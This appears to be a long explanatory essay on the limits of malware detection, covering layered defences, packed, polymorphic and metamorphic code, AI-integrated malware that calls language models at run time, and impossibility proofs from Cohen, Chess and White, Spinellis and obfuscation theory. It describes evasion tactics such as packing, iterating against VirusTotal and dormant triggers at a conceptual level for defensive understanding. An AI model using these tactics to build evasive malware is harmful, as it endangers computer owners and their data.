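# The limits of detecting adaptive AI-generated malicious code

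## How malicious code is detected and how it can adapt

Malware, or malicious code, is software written to act against the interests of the computer's owner. Some malware steals passwords, some encrypts files so that an attacker can demand a ransom for the key, and some secretly gives an attacker control of the computer. Antivirus programs and similar products try to recognise malware and stop it. Since about 1990, malware writers have varied their code so that new copies don't match the products' records of known malware. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write and rewrite programs on request, and security researchers now ask whether this gives attackers the advantage.

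The definition depends on the owner's interests, which nobody can determine from the code alone. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker that the owner wants, or a trade-off that the user knowingly accepts. Theorists therefore often work with the narrower notion of a computer virus, a program that copies itself, possibly altered, into other programs. Security companies have to deal with the wider category, and they receive so many files that software has to do nearly all of the sorting. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025 (cited in *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026).

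### One file and five layers of defence

An attacker might email a company's accounts clerk a program disguised as an invoice viewer. If the clerk opens it, the program will collect the passwords saved in the web browser and send them to a server the attacker rents. Several defences could prevent this, and each relies on different evidence.

The oldest detection method is the signature, a pattern taken from known malware that a scanner looks for in files. It may be a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, or a sequence of bytes that analysts have found in one malicious program and nowhere else. *Metamorphism* (2026), a mathematical paper on self-rewriting viruses, gives sixteen bytes as the amount of unique code a scanner needs. Signature scanning is fast and seldom flags a harmless file, but it depends on someone having caught the malware before. A malicious invoice viewer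 built this morning has no signature yet. The US standards agency NIST warned in a 2013 guide that signature-based tools cannot keep up with attackers who send a unique program to each victim.

A static classifier, a machine-learning model that judges a program by its contents without running it, may still catch the new file. It has learned from many labelled files which text strings, system functions and byte distributions tend to appear in malware. The invoice viewer may resemble older password stealers closely enough to be flagged. However, these features only correlate with malice, and attackers can easily change many of them. The correlations also weaken over time. Saul and colleagues trained a static classifier on Windows files from September 2019 and earlier, then tested it on files from later months. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged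 files that were malware, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year.

The next step is dynamic analysis, which judges a program by what it does when run. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated test machine that records the processes the program starts, the files it touches and the connections it opens. This exposes the invoice viewer only if it reads the browser's password store during the test. According to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025), dynamic analysis raises fewer false alarms than static analysis, but a test run exercises only part of a program, and some malicious code stays dormant until a particular condition holds. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) notes that running files also takes processor time and memory, which limits how many a defender can examine this way.

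Suppose the file passes all three checks and the clerk opens it. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that continuously watches activity on a computer and reports or stops suspicious behaviour. Its advantage over the sandbox is that it observes the program on the real machine, with the user's files. But the program is already running by then, and may do some harm before EDR detects it. Harmless software also does many of the same things as malicious software. For example, a legitimate password manager reads the browser's saved passwords when its owner asks it to import them.

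The last layer of detection works outside the machine, by monitoring network traffic and account sign-ins. Network monitoring can block traffic to addresses with a bad reputation or compare traffic with its usual pattern. NIST notes that tools that make this comparison can report a large deviation but typically cannot identify malware as the cause. Account monitoring can reveal password theft after it has happened, for example when somebody uses the clerk's password at three in the morning from a country where the company has no staff. It may miss an intruder whose sign-in looks like the clerk's own.

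*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (Unit 42, 2026), a study by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a real file that took a similar route. It was an installer disguised as a recipe finder, and it turned up in more than 50 organisations. Static checks did not flag it at first because it carried a code signature, a cryptographic mark of who published a program. Behavioural analysis then found that few other programs in the organisation came from that publisher and that the file's contents were almost random, a sign of compression or encryption. The sandbox verdict triggered the block. Unit 42 reports that the program never ran successfully on a protected machine. This is a vendor's account of its own product and covers only machines with that product installed, but it shows how a later layer can catch what an earlier one misses.

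### False positives and false negatives

A detector can flag a harmless program as malicious (a false positive) or miss a malicious one (a false negative). Either error is easy to eliminate on its own because, as Evans observes, a detector that flags nothing has no false positives, and one that flags everything has no false negatives. Vendors have to balance annoying their customers with false positives against missing too much malicious code.

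Catching malware without raising too many false alarms is hard because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro model the sandbox reports of 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs. It caught 96.2 per cent of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8 per cent of the harmless programs, a rate the researchers judged too high for practical use. In one error, the model treated a change to the computer's internet proxy settings as suspicious, although 158 of 7,006 harmless programs in the collection made the same change.

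Take a company whose machines meet a million unfamiliar files, a thousand of them malicious. At Gemini's rates the company would catch 962 of the thousand and receive about 88,000 false alarms. Trident, the system that Saul and colleagues went on to build, takes a majority vote among a static classifier, a set of behaviour rules written by the model, and the model's own reading of the report. It caught 96.4 per cent of the malware and flagged 0.03 per cent of the harmless files, which in the same company would mean 964 catches and about 300 false alarms. The two detection rates are nearly identical, and only one of the systems is usable. (The test files date from 2019 and 2020, so the figures are a poor guide to how either would do against current malware.)

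### Packed, polymorphic and metamorphic code

Attackers put much of their effort to avoid detection into changing how a file looks. The most common method is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself in memory when run. The packed file shares almost no bytes with the original but runs the same program. Publishers of ordinary software also pack files, so packing alone does not show that a file is malicious. Defenders can run the file until it has unpacked itself and then apply static analysis to the unpacked code. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) describes this combination as hybrid analysis.

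The body of an early encrypted virus looked different in each copy, but the short routine that decrypted it stayed the same, so scanners could detect the virus with a signature for that routine. Polymorphic malware changes the decryption routine in each copy as well, while the underlying program stays the same. To detect it, scanners began using emulation, which means running the file on a simulated processor until the decrypted body appears, then checking the body against known signatures.

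Metamorphic malware rewrites its own program code from one copy to the next. A polymorphic virus keeps the same body but encrypts it differently in each copy, so emulation can expose the body by letting the virus decrypt itself. Emulation does not undo the rewriting in a metamorphic virus, which, as *Metamorphism* explains, needs neither a decryption routine nor a constant body, only an engine that rewrites the code. If too little code survives from one copy to the next to make a signature, the defender has to detect the malware by its behaviour.

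### How malicious code adapts

Adaptive malicious code is a broader term than either of these, and it covers three processes that put different demands on a defender.

An attacker can vary malware from copy to copy without knowing anything about the defender. The attacker, or an engine inside the malware, produces many versions so that a signature for one may not match the others. This was routine long before language models. NIST's guide already described toolkits with user-friendly interfaces that let unskilled attackers create customised malware.

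Attackers who rebuild malware after it is detected can learn from the detection. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers submit early versions to services such as VirusTotal, which runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines and shows their verdicts. The developers then modify the code until no engine flags it. Defenders also adapt by collecting new samples, having experts label them and retraining their classifiers, which Saul and colleagues describe as slow and costly. Much therefore depends on which side can adapt faster and for less money. Automated rebuilding, in which AI agents notice that a tool has been detected, change it and redeploy it, would speed up the attackers' side.

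When malware generates code at run time, part of its malicious code does not exist until the program is on the victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls this "just-in-time" AI. The malware sends a request to a language model while running and executes the code it receives, whereas older malware carried those functions in its own file. A scanner cannot match a signature against code that has not been generated yet. However, the file must still contain what it needs to query the model, such as access keys and prompts, and analysts can search for these. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*, a summary of a conference talk, describes a search through a year of VirusTotal files for the access keys that model providers issue. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys, and by also searching for embedded prompts, the researchers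 found previously unidentified malware. Network monitoring tools can also record requests to a model provider, although legitimate software in many offices now sends much the same traffic.

### What "AI-generated" can mean

Reports of "AI malware" mix at least three things. A programmer may write malicious code with AI help, an AI system may write the whole program, or the malware may call a model while it runs. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), a post from the security group Cisco Talos, calls this third kind "AI-integrated malware". A person can write malware that calls a model, and malware written entirely by a model may use no AI when it runs.

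Published counts seldom separate AI-written code from programs that call a model. The security company Arctic Wolf included both when it counted over 22,000 files that matched its AI-related search rules in the year to February 2026. Unit 42 gathered 405 samples under criteria loose enough to admit cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* defines the category more strictly, as software whose core development or run-time behaviour depends on generative AI, but this still covers five types, from model-generated code to malware that contains its own model. Talos's search tool partly addresses the problem by grading the files it finds. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the lowest grade means only that a file contains AI-related text, while the next requires a combination of traces suggesting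 that the AI component works.

Whether AI wrote the code is even harder to establish. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, an interview by Zorz (2026), the threat analyst Lindsay Kaye lists signs that suggest a model wrote a script: a tidy comment on every function, uniform log messages and the occasional emoji. Comments disappear when a developer compiles the program into machine instructions. Kaye was not aware of having taken apart any malware in that job that was written entirely by AI. A claim that a program is "AI-generated" is therefore often an inference from style, and a fairly weak one if only the compiled file is available.

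### Appearance and behaviour

Who wrote the code matters less for detection than the fact that code can look different and still do the same thing. The attacker can pack the invoice viewer, pad it with irrelevant instructions or have a model rewrite it in another programming language, but it must still obtain the clerk's passwords and get them to the attacker. Saul and colleagues treat behaviour as much harder to disguise than file contents, because the attacker has to preserve the malicious effect.

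Experiments and field reports partly support this. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compared scripts written by language models with the real malware they were meant to reproduce, and ran the generated scripts in a sandbox. The generated text often differed from the original, but the intended malicious behaviour remained. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a malicious downloader, padded with what was probably AI-written filler, that checks the computer's daylight-saving status 32 times. The checks make the script look like routine administration without changing its purpose. Markovic reports a Windows program that polls four commercial models on what to do next, but even this program limits them to a fixed list of actions. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it executes. However, the endpoint and network records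 behind that conclusion end in June 2025, more than a year before publication, and models have improved a good deal since.

Detecting malicious code by its behaviour is also imperfect. Password-stealing code can reach the same passwords through different sequences of actions, and a detector trained on behaviour may learn accidental correlations from its examples. Saul and colleagues cite an analysis in which many such classifiers had done this and then failed on real-world data. Evans sees no theoretical reason why software that watches and interrupts programs could not be perfect. The difficulty is to define malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop all of it while leaving useful programs alone. Whether the advertisement replacer is malicious, for example, depends on what its owner wanted.

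In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus. His theorem concerns all possible programs, so a real detector could still be right about nearly every file it checks, or it could be nearly useless. Only measurement can show how much malware real detectors catch, how many false alarms they raise, and how much each side must spend to stay ahead of the other. Language models could change these quantities.

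## Proofs that no program can detect every virus

Cohen's proof grew out of an experiment. On 3 November 1983 he had the idea of a self-spreading program, which Len Adleman suggested calling a virus, and after eight hours' work he had one running on a shared Unix computer (Cohen, 1987, *Computer Viruses*). The administrators approved five trials. The program gave him full control of the system in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes.

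Cohen defined a virus as a program that copies itself, possibly altered, into other programs, whether or not it does harm. One of his examples asks the user's permission and then compresses the programs it infects to save disk space. He also asked whether a defender could write a program that recognises every virus. No one can, and the reason goes back to a result that Alan Turing published in 1936 about a simpler question.

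### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to write a program that takes any program as input and always reports correctly whether that program will finish or run for ever. Many cases are easy, since a program that never jumps back to an earlier instruction always finishes. Other cases are very hard. For example, a short program can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop when it finds them. It never stops, because no such numbers exist, but nobody could be sure of that until mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which took them more than 350 years.

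Evans explains why two obvious methods of deciding whether a program will ever stop do not work. The first is to run the program and wait, but a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next one. The second is to watch for the machine to return to an exact earlier state, which would show that it will repeat the same steps for ever. But with unlimited memory, a program can run for ever without repeating a state, for example by writing one zero after another along an endless tape.

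Turing proved that every method fails. Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. A programmer could then write a program T that runs H on T's own text and does the opposite of what H reports. If H reports that T halts, T goes into an endless loop. If H reports that T runs for ever, T stops. H is wrong about T in both cases, so no program can do what H was supposed to do. (There is nothing suspect about a program using its own text. A virus does so whenever it copies itself.)

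Evans extends this to viruses by a reduction, a proof that solving one problem would also solve another already known to be unsolvable. Evans starts with any program P and redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of the files, which are discarded when P finishes, so that P cannot infect anything itself. Evans then adds a step after P that infects a file. The combined program behaves as a virus exactly when P halts. A perfect virus detector could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist. If P is the search for a counterexample to Fermat, a detector that correctly classified the combined program as clean would in effect have settled Fermat's Last Theorem.

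The same reduction works with almost any other action in place of the infecting step. The fake invoice viewer from the previous section does not copy itself, so it is not a virus in Cohen's sense. But if the infecting step is replaced with one that sends the browser's saved passwords to a stranger's server, the reduction shows that no program can recognise every password stealer.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. *Computer Virus Infections*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency, applies the theorem to the property of being infected.

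Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A scanner can always check whether a file contains a particular sequence of sixteen bytes, which is why signatures work, but it cannot always determine whether the file, once run, will ever write those bytes into another file.

### Cohen's contradictory program

Cohen's first proof, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), applied Turing's trick directly to viruses, without going through the halting problem.

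Suppose a perfect detector, D, can take the text of any program and always correctly label it "virus" or "not a virus". We could then write a program called CV, short for "contradictory virus", that runs D on CV's own text. CV infects another program if D labels CV "not a virus", and infects nothing if D labels CV "virus".

If D classifies CV as a virus, CV never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. D was supposed to be right about every program, so D cannot exist.

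Cohen proved that every detector gets at least one program wrong. People often summarise this as "every detector misses some virus", but a detector that flags every file misses none, and its error on CV is a false positive. A detector that never raises a false alarm must miss a virus, because its own CV will infect. Adding CV to the detector as a special case does not help, because the amended detector is a new program and someone can build a new CV around it.

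Critics have found faults in Cohen's argument. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, reports one that Franz Steinparz noticed in 1991. If the detector D is itself a virus, then CV infects something by running D, so D is right to answer "virus". Strictly, Cohen ruled out only perfect detectors that are not themselves viruses. The flaw is minor, and a proof by reduction avoids it. In Evans's version, the program under examination never runs the detector, so it doesn't matter whether the detector is a virus. Cohen published a more formal proof in 1989, also by reduction from the halting problem.

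Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998) raised a more basic objection in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection*. The routines in CV called "infect" and "do damage" play no part in the proof's logic. If we replace them with an instruction that sets a variable to zero and adjust the description of D to match, the proof still works. They concluded that Cohen had proved a standard result about program equality and had named viral behaviour without modelling it.

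They are right that Cohen's sketch never specifies the infecting routine. But any routine that really does infect files can easily fill the gap, and Cohen had already written one. Rice's theorem would lead one to expect that the routine can be swapped for another. The proof is about programs in general, including viruses.

### Whether two programs do the same thing

A defender who has caught one copy of a virus wants to recognise the next copy even if its code has changed. Cohen pointed out that a virus can add harmless statements between its necessary ones when it copies itself, so a single virus can have a huge number of versions. He proved that no program can always determine whether two versions do the same thing.

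The proof uses a similar method. Let D now be a program that always reports correctly whether any two programs are equivalent. A virus can have two versions, P1 and P2, that are identical except for one line, and each runs D on the pair. If D reports that they are equivalent, P1 prints a 1 and P2 prints a 0, so D is wrong. If D reports that they differ, neither prints anything and they do exactly the same thing, so D is wrong again.

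*Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post by Juan Tapiador on the blog 3OHA, describes Cohen's proof as showing that nobody can decide in general whether two programs are evolutions of the same virus. The proof is narrower than that. P1 and P2 come from the same virus whatever D outputs, and the undecidable question is whether they behave alike. This still matters for malware that rewrites itself, because a defender who wants to match a rewritten copy to a known original by its behavior has to answer the same question. The defender may still succeed with most real pairs, especially if the rewriting follows a few fixed rules.

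### Detection by behaviour

Cohen also considered detectors that judge a program by what it does. He observed that a virus uses the same system services as any other program, so the defender has to define which uses are legitimate and find a way to detect the rest. He used the example of a compiler to argue that precise detection by behaviour is also undecidable.

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and developers routinely use a compiler to build its own next version. This is an infection by Cohen's definition, because the compiler has modified another program to include an evolved version of itself. It does so only when it receives particular source code. Cohen argued that detecting when the viral behaviour will occur requires recognising a virus from the appearance of that source code, which he had already proved impossible in general.

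The argument has a gap. In the 1984 text, detection by behaviour "depends on" detection by appearance, so Cohen needed to show that there is no other way to detect the behaviour. There seems to be another way, since a monitor could let the compiler run and look at what it writes without first judging the source code. In the 1987 version, detection by behaviour "leads to" detection by appearance. That would require a method for turning any behavioural detector into one that works on appearance, and Cohen does not give one.

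Whether Cohen's conclusion holds depends on what the detector has to establish. If it has to report whether a program will ever infect anything, the conclusion is correct, and proving it doesn't require the compiler. A detector that runs the program in a simulated computer before giving a verdict is still an algorithm that takes a program and returns an answer, so Evans's reduction applies to it as much as to a scanner that only reads the file. The program may infect something at the next step, however long the simulation has run without an infection.

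A monitor on the real machine has the easier task of checking whether a program is now attempting some specified act, such as opening the browser's password store or writing to a program file. It does not have to predict anything, and it can in principle catch every such attempt and block it before it takes effect. Evans believes this kind of behavioural detector could in theory be perfect.

Thimbleby and colleagues seem to disagree. They write that "gatekeeper" programs, which are meant to stop malicious code by intercepting its actions, "cannot work in general". But they grant that a gatekeeper can usefully intercept certain well-defined classes of operation. They object that it then typically prompts the user to decide whether to allow the operation, which leaves a person to answer questions that no program can always answer.

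A monitor can detect that a compiler is writing a program file, but this does not establish whether the compiler is a virus. That depends on whether the new file is an evolved copy of the compiler, which is a question about what the two programs do, and such questions are undecidable in general. The monitor could block all writing to program files, which would stop every virus that spreads by modifying them, but nobody could then compile or update software on that machine. Cohen found the same trade-off in prevention. He could prove a system safe only if its users shared nothing with one another or could not run programs of their own choosing.

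### One virus that no detector handles perfectly

Cohen qualified his result by saying that although no program detects all viruses, "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme". His example virus puts a fixed marker at the start of every file it infects, so a scanner that checks for the marker will find it. Cohen's remark is true of a virus that never changes, since the defender can keep a copy and compare files against it. It is also true of a virus with a billion versions, because the defender can in principle list them all.

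In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), David Chess and Steve White proved that the remark is false for some viruses with infinitely many versions.

They first needed to define what makes different programs the same virus. As 3OHA explains it, they used the viral set, which is a set of programs, made as large as possible, in which every member eventually produces every other. One program eventually produces another if it writes out the other program directly or through a chain of intermediate programs. A virus that copies itself exactly is a viral set with one member, while the versions of a polymorphic virus form a larger set.

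Chess and White then described a virus, W, whose versions all have the same design. Each contains a subroutine that it runs on its own text. If the subroutine returns "true", the program stops. Otherwise the program replaces the subroutine with a randomly chosen one and spreads. In one version, the subroutine always returns "false", so that version always spreads. Because the replacement is random, its descendants can contain any subroutine.

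Let C be any program proposed as a detector for W, and let s be the program that has W's design and C as its subroutine. If C returns "true" for s, s stops without spreading, so it is not a version of W or of any other virus, and C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "false", s spreads. It can produce the other versions of W and they can produce it, so s belongs to W and C has missed it. If C never returns an answer, it has also failed as a detector.

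The result holds even under a lenient definition of detection. Selçuk and colleagues require a detector for a virus to return "true" for every program infected with that virus and "false" for every program infected with no virus. For programs infected with some other virus, it may return either. A detector for W may therefore confuse W with any other virus, but it still fails, because when C flags s, s is not a virus of any kind.

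The two theorems differ in the order of their quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is":

- Cohen proved that for every detector there is a program that it gets wrong.
- Chess and White proved that there is a virus such that every detector gets some program wrong when it tries to detect that virus.

The second statement is stronger, just as "one key opens every lock" is stronger than "every lock has a key". A single virus can defeat every possible detector because W is an infinite family of programs. The program that defeats a particular detector is still tailored to that detector, as in Cohen's proof, but Chess and White arranged for all these programs to count as versions of one virus.

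Cohen's remark therefore needs a qualification. A defender can always detect a particular virus if it has finitely many versions, or if false positives are acceptable. Otherwise, as Chess and White stressed, even a defender who has a sample and has analysed it fully may not be able to detect the virus.

### Harder questions, and narrower ones

In *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988), Adleman, who had given viruses their name, treated a virus as a function that turns any program into an infected version of it. Depending on the circumstances, the infected program may do damage, infect other programs or behave just like the original. He proved that recognising viruses in this sense is harder than the halting problem. If a detector could always find out whether a given program halts, it could recognise the simple kind of virus that Evans defines by checking whether a search for the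 moment of infection ever ends. It still could not recognise all of Adleman's viruses, because his definition includes a condition that must hold for every program the virus might infect and every situation in which the infected program might run. Formally, the set of these viruses is Π₂-complete, while the halting problem is Σ₁-complete.

Other researchers have studied narrower tasks in everyday malware analysis. Selçuk and colleagues review three of them, all proved undecidable by reduction from the halting problem.

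No algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will unpack hidden code when it runs. In 2006, Paul Royal and colleagues modelled a packed program as a machine together with its input, and asked whether the input contains another program that the machine will go on to run. No algorithm can always answer this because the unpacking may come after some arbitrary computation, and no algorithm can always tell whether a computation will finish.

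David Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that no program can detect all trigger-based behaviour, meaning malicious actions that stay hidden until some condition holds, such as a date, a system event or a command sent over the network. Since a programmer can make the condition depend on any computation, a tool that always uncovered such behaviour would solve the halting problem. This puts a theoretical limit on sandboxes, because an analyst cannot in general be certain that a test run that shows nothing malicious has exercised everything the program might do.

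Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2005 for templates, which are hand-written descriptions of a malicious behaviour such as sending mass email. They wanted a tool that could find the behaviour in a program's instructions however the code was written. They proved that no tool can do this perfectly for every template and every program.

The teams that proved these three results still wrote programs to attempt the tasks, and tested them on real malware.

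### What the proofs assume

The proofs apply to programs of any size, running for any length of time on a machine with unlimited memory. In *Modeling Computer Viruses*, van Zelst (2008) calls the claim that "virus detection is undecidable" very imprecise for this reason. The precise claim is that no method can decide, for every machine of infinite capacity and every program, whether the program is a virus for that machine. Detection may still be decidable for a specific type of computer and a limited class of programs. Real computers have finite memory, and Spinellis showed in 2003 that detecting viruses of bounded length is decidable, though NP-complete.

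The words "for that machine" also matter because a file is a virus only in relation to the system that runs it. In Cohen's formal theory, any finite sequence of symbols is a virus for some machine, since one can always design a machine that responds to the sequence by copying it.

Van Zelst doubts that Turing machines, the idealised computers used in most of these proofs, are a suitable model of infection, as do Thimbleby and colleagues. An ordinary Turing machine runs one program, so there is no other program on it to infect. Van Zelst adds that Cohen's formal definitions leave the machine's starting state unclear and allow it to begin with infinitely long input. These criticisms are reasonable, but they have not overturned the result, as van Zelst acknowledges. Thimbleby and colleagues built a replacement model in which programs have names and can alter one another, and found that detecting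 malicious programs was undecidable there too.

The proofs also require a detector to make no errors, so they don't distinguish one that is wrong about one program in a trillion from one that guesses at random. Cohen expected defenders to accept some false positives and some missed viruses in order to catch many of the rest. Bergstra and Ponse, in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, suggest replacing virus detection with an assessment of the security risk a program poses, defined so that it is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

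The proofs do not depend on who or what wrote the code. They cover every possible program, including any that a language model could write, and detecting malicious code was already undecidable when people wrote all of it. A detector built on a language model is also a program, so there is some program it classifies incorrectly. If language models have changed the contest between malware writers and defenders, they have done so by changing which programs people write, how many, and at what cost, none of which the theorems address.

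Chess and White thought their result would have little immediate effect on real virus detection. They thought its main practical use was to dispel the idea that a defender with a copy of a virus can always write a detector for it that has no false positives. Even their undetectable virus, W, would give a real antivirus company little trouble. Every version of W has the same design around the changing subroutine, so a scanner could catch them all by flagging every program built that way. Its only false positives would be programs that are built like W but stop before spreading, and hardly anyone would have a reason to write one.

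## Results for bounded programs and imperfect detectors

The proofs in the previous section apply to programs with unlimited memory and detectors that make no errors. Real computers have finite memory, so even the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. A program that runs for more steps than its machine has possible states must have returned to an earlier state, so without new input it will never stop. A detector could therefore simulate the program for that many steps and find out everything it will ever do.

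Evans notes that this is impossible in practice. The simplest computers on sale have at least 16 kilobytes of memory, and 16 kilobytes can be in 2 to the power of 131,072 different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Finite memory makes a perfect detector possible, but this one would never finish. Whether a faster one could exist is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

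### Mutating viruses and satisfiability

Spinellis studied a task much closer to what antivirus scanners do. The defender only has to decide whether a given file is a mutated copy of a known virus. The virus has a bounded length, and the defender knows what kind of computer it runs on.

A virus that never changes is easy to detect. A standard algorithm can search a file of N characters for a pattern of M characters in at most N + M steps. Spinellis proved that detecting mutating viruses is NP-complete, which means that the problem is solvable in principle but no known method stays fast on all large cases.

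The proof is a reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula makes the formula true. For example, "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀" is true when x₀ is false and x₁ is true. N variables have 2ᴺ combinations of values, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time for every formula.

For any formula, Spinellis described a virus that tests the formula as it spreads. Each copy contains the formula, a counter and a mark that is either "true" or "false". The first copy has its counter at zero and its mark at "false". To make the next copy, the virus does the following:

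1. It reads the binary digits of the counter as values for the variables and evaluates the formula.
2. It sets the new copy's mark to "true" if the formula came out true or the old mark was already "true".
3. It adds one to the counter.

After 2ᴺ generations the virus has tried every combination, and the mark is "true" exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Counter values 0 and 1 do not satisfy the formula above, but 2 does. The mark then stays "true", so the fourth generation carries a "true" mark.

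Now suppose that someone gives a detector a file with the final counter value and the mark "true", and asks whether it is a descendant of the first copy. The correct answer is yes exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A detector that was always right and always fast would therefore solve satisfiability fast, and with it every other problem in the class NP. (Strictly, the reduction shows only that detection is at least as hard as satisfiability. To be NP-complete, a problem must also have "yes" answers that are quick to check. This virus meets that condition, because anyone who is given the right combination of values can test it.)

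The proof concerns the hardest cases, which have little in common with the files that scanners check in practice. It relies on a copy that the virus reaches only after 2ᴺ generations, where N is the number of variables in the formula. With 100 variables and a billion generations a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Satisfiability is also often easy in practice, and engineers routinely use programs called solvers to settle very large formulas. The theorem does not show what share of real mutating malware is hard to identify.

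The difficulty also disappears if the detector may make a few mistakes. Spinellis notes that a scanner could flag every file with this virus's structure, whatever its counter and mark. It would run in time proportional to the file's length. Its false positives would be files marked "true" whose formula cannot be satisfied, and users would probably never encounter one.

Spinellis left open whether viruses could mutate so much that this remedy stops working. The less code the copies share, the shorter the pattern a scanner can look for, and the more harmless files will match it. An 18-gigabyte disk full of music files, for example, is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern by chance, but almost certainly not a given sixteen-byte pattern. The limit on scanning therefore depends on how much code real malware keeps constant as it mutates, which has to be measured.

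### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

Obfuscation turns a program into one that does the same thing but is hard to understand. Software publishers use it to protect their products, and malware authors use it to hinder analysis. If perfect obfuscation were possible, a defender could learn nothing from a program's code and would have to rely on running it.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) defined a precise standard for obfuscation called the virtual black box. An obfuscator meets this standard if anything a reader can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code could also be worked out by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. They proved that no obfuscator can meet it for every program.

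Their simplest counterexample is a program with two functions and two secret numbers. The first function returns the second secret when it receives the first secret, and returns zero otherwise. The second function takes a program as input and reports whether that program turns the first secret into the second. Someone who can only run the two functions has almost no chance of guessing the first secret, and so almost no chance of distinguishing this program from one whose first function always returns zero. Someone who has the code can feed the first function to the second and get "yes". This works however thoroughly an obfuscator scrambles the code, because the scrambled function still does the same thing.

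The proof that general obfuscation is impossible relies on a program nobody would write for any other purpose. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) notes that the proof leaves room for techniques that work on a practical subset of programs. Some useful functions can even be hidden completely. The paper gives the example of point functions, which respond to a single input, as a password check does.

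Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Barak and colleagues asked whether something similar holds for finite circuits, which always finish. They conjectured that static analysis, which reads a circuit without running it, cannot feasibly reveal any property of the circuit's behaviour that testing cannot. They left this conjecture open, but used the counterexample to show that a more general version, covering questions about restricted sets of circuits, is false if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. In that case, the result favours defenders, because for some restricted sets of circuits, reading the code reveals what no feasible amount of testing could.

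Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and do the same thing. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, illustrates how strong even this standard is with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One program takes an even number above 2, searches for two primes that add up to it, and returns "true" if it finds them. Another returns "true" for every even number above 2 without searching. If the conjecture is correct, the two programs do the same thing, and a reader of the obfuscated code could not tell which one it came from.

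For twelve years nobody knew how to build such an obfuscator. Garg and colleagues proposed a candidate in 2013, and *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) proved that one exists if four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This progress made the stronger standard, black-box hiding, look less achievable. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) had shown that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for all circuits, black-box hiding fails for large families of useful programs, including many encryption algorithms, when someone reading the program has certain extra information.

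The known methods are also extremely inefficient. Barak reports that a 2014 implementation turned a circuit of 16 simple logic gates into 31 gigabytes. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes one early line of constructions whose output, even after improvements, grew with the fifth power of the input's size, so doubling the size of the program made the output 32 times as large. Later work has reduced the overhead in special cases, but the general construction by Jain and colleagues is far from the near-linear growth that ordinary software would need.

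Even a perfect, efficient obfuscator would not settle whether malware can be detected. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides differences between programs that do the same thing, and such programs are equally malicious. It would remove many of the textual clues that signatures and static classifiers use, but an obfuscated password stealer would still have to read the passwords and send them somewhere. The theory mostly treats a program as a single function that maps inputs to outputs without side effects, whereas malware does its harm through side effects on files, accounts and networks, where a monitor can observe them.

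The impossibility theorem doesn't give defenders a practical method either. It guarantees that some programs leak information when obfuscated, but a given piece of malware may not be one of them. Most malware authors need only delay the defender for a few days, a much lower standard than either of the two that cryptographers have studied.

### A detector with a mathematical guarantee

Some researchers offer guarantees for malware detectors, and these need not contradict Cohen's proof that no program detects every virus. For example, a tool could explore everything a program can do in its first million steps and report whether it opens the browser's password store during those steps. In principle, the report could always be correct. The guarantee would still hold if the program opened the store at step 1,000,001, because it doesn't cover that step. Developers can always avoid undecidability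 by narrowing a guarantee, so its value depends on which behavior it excludes.

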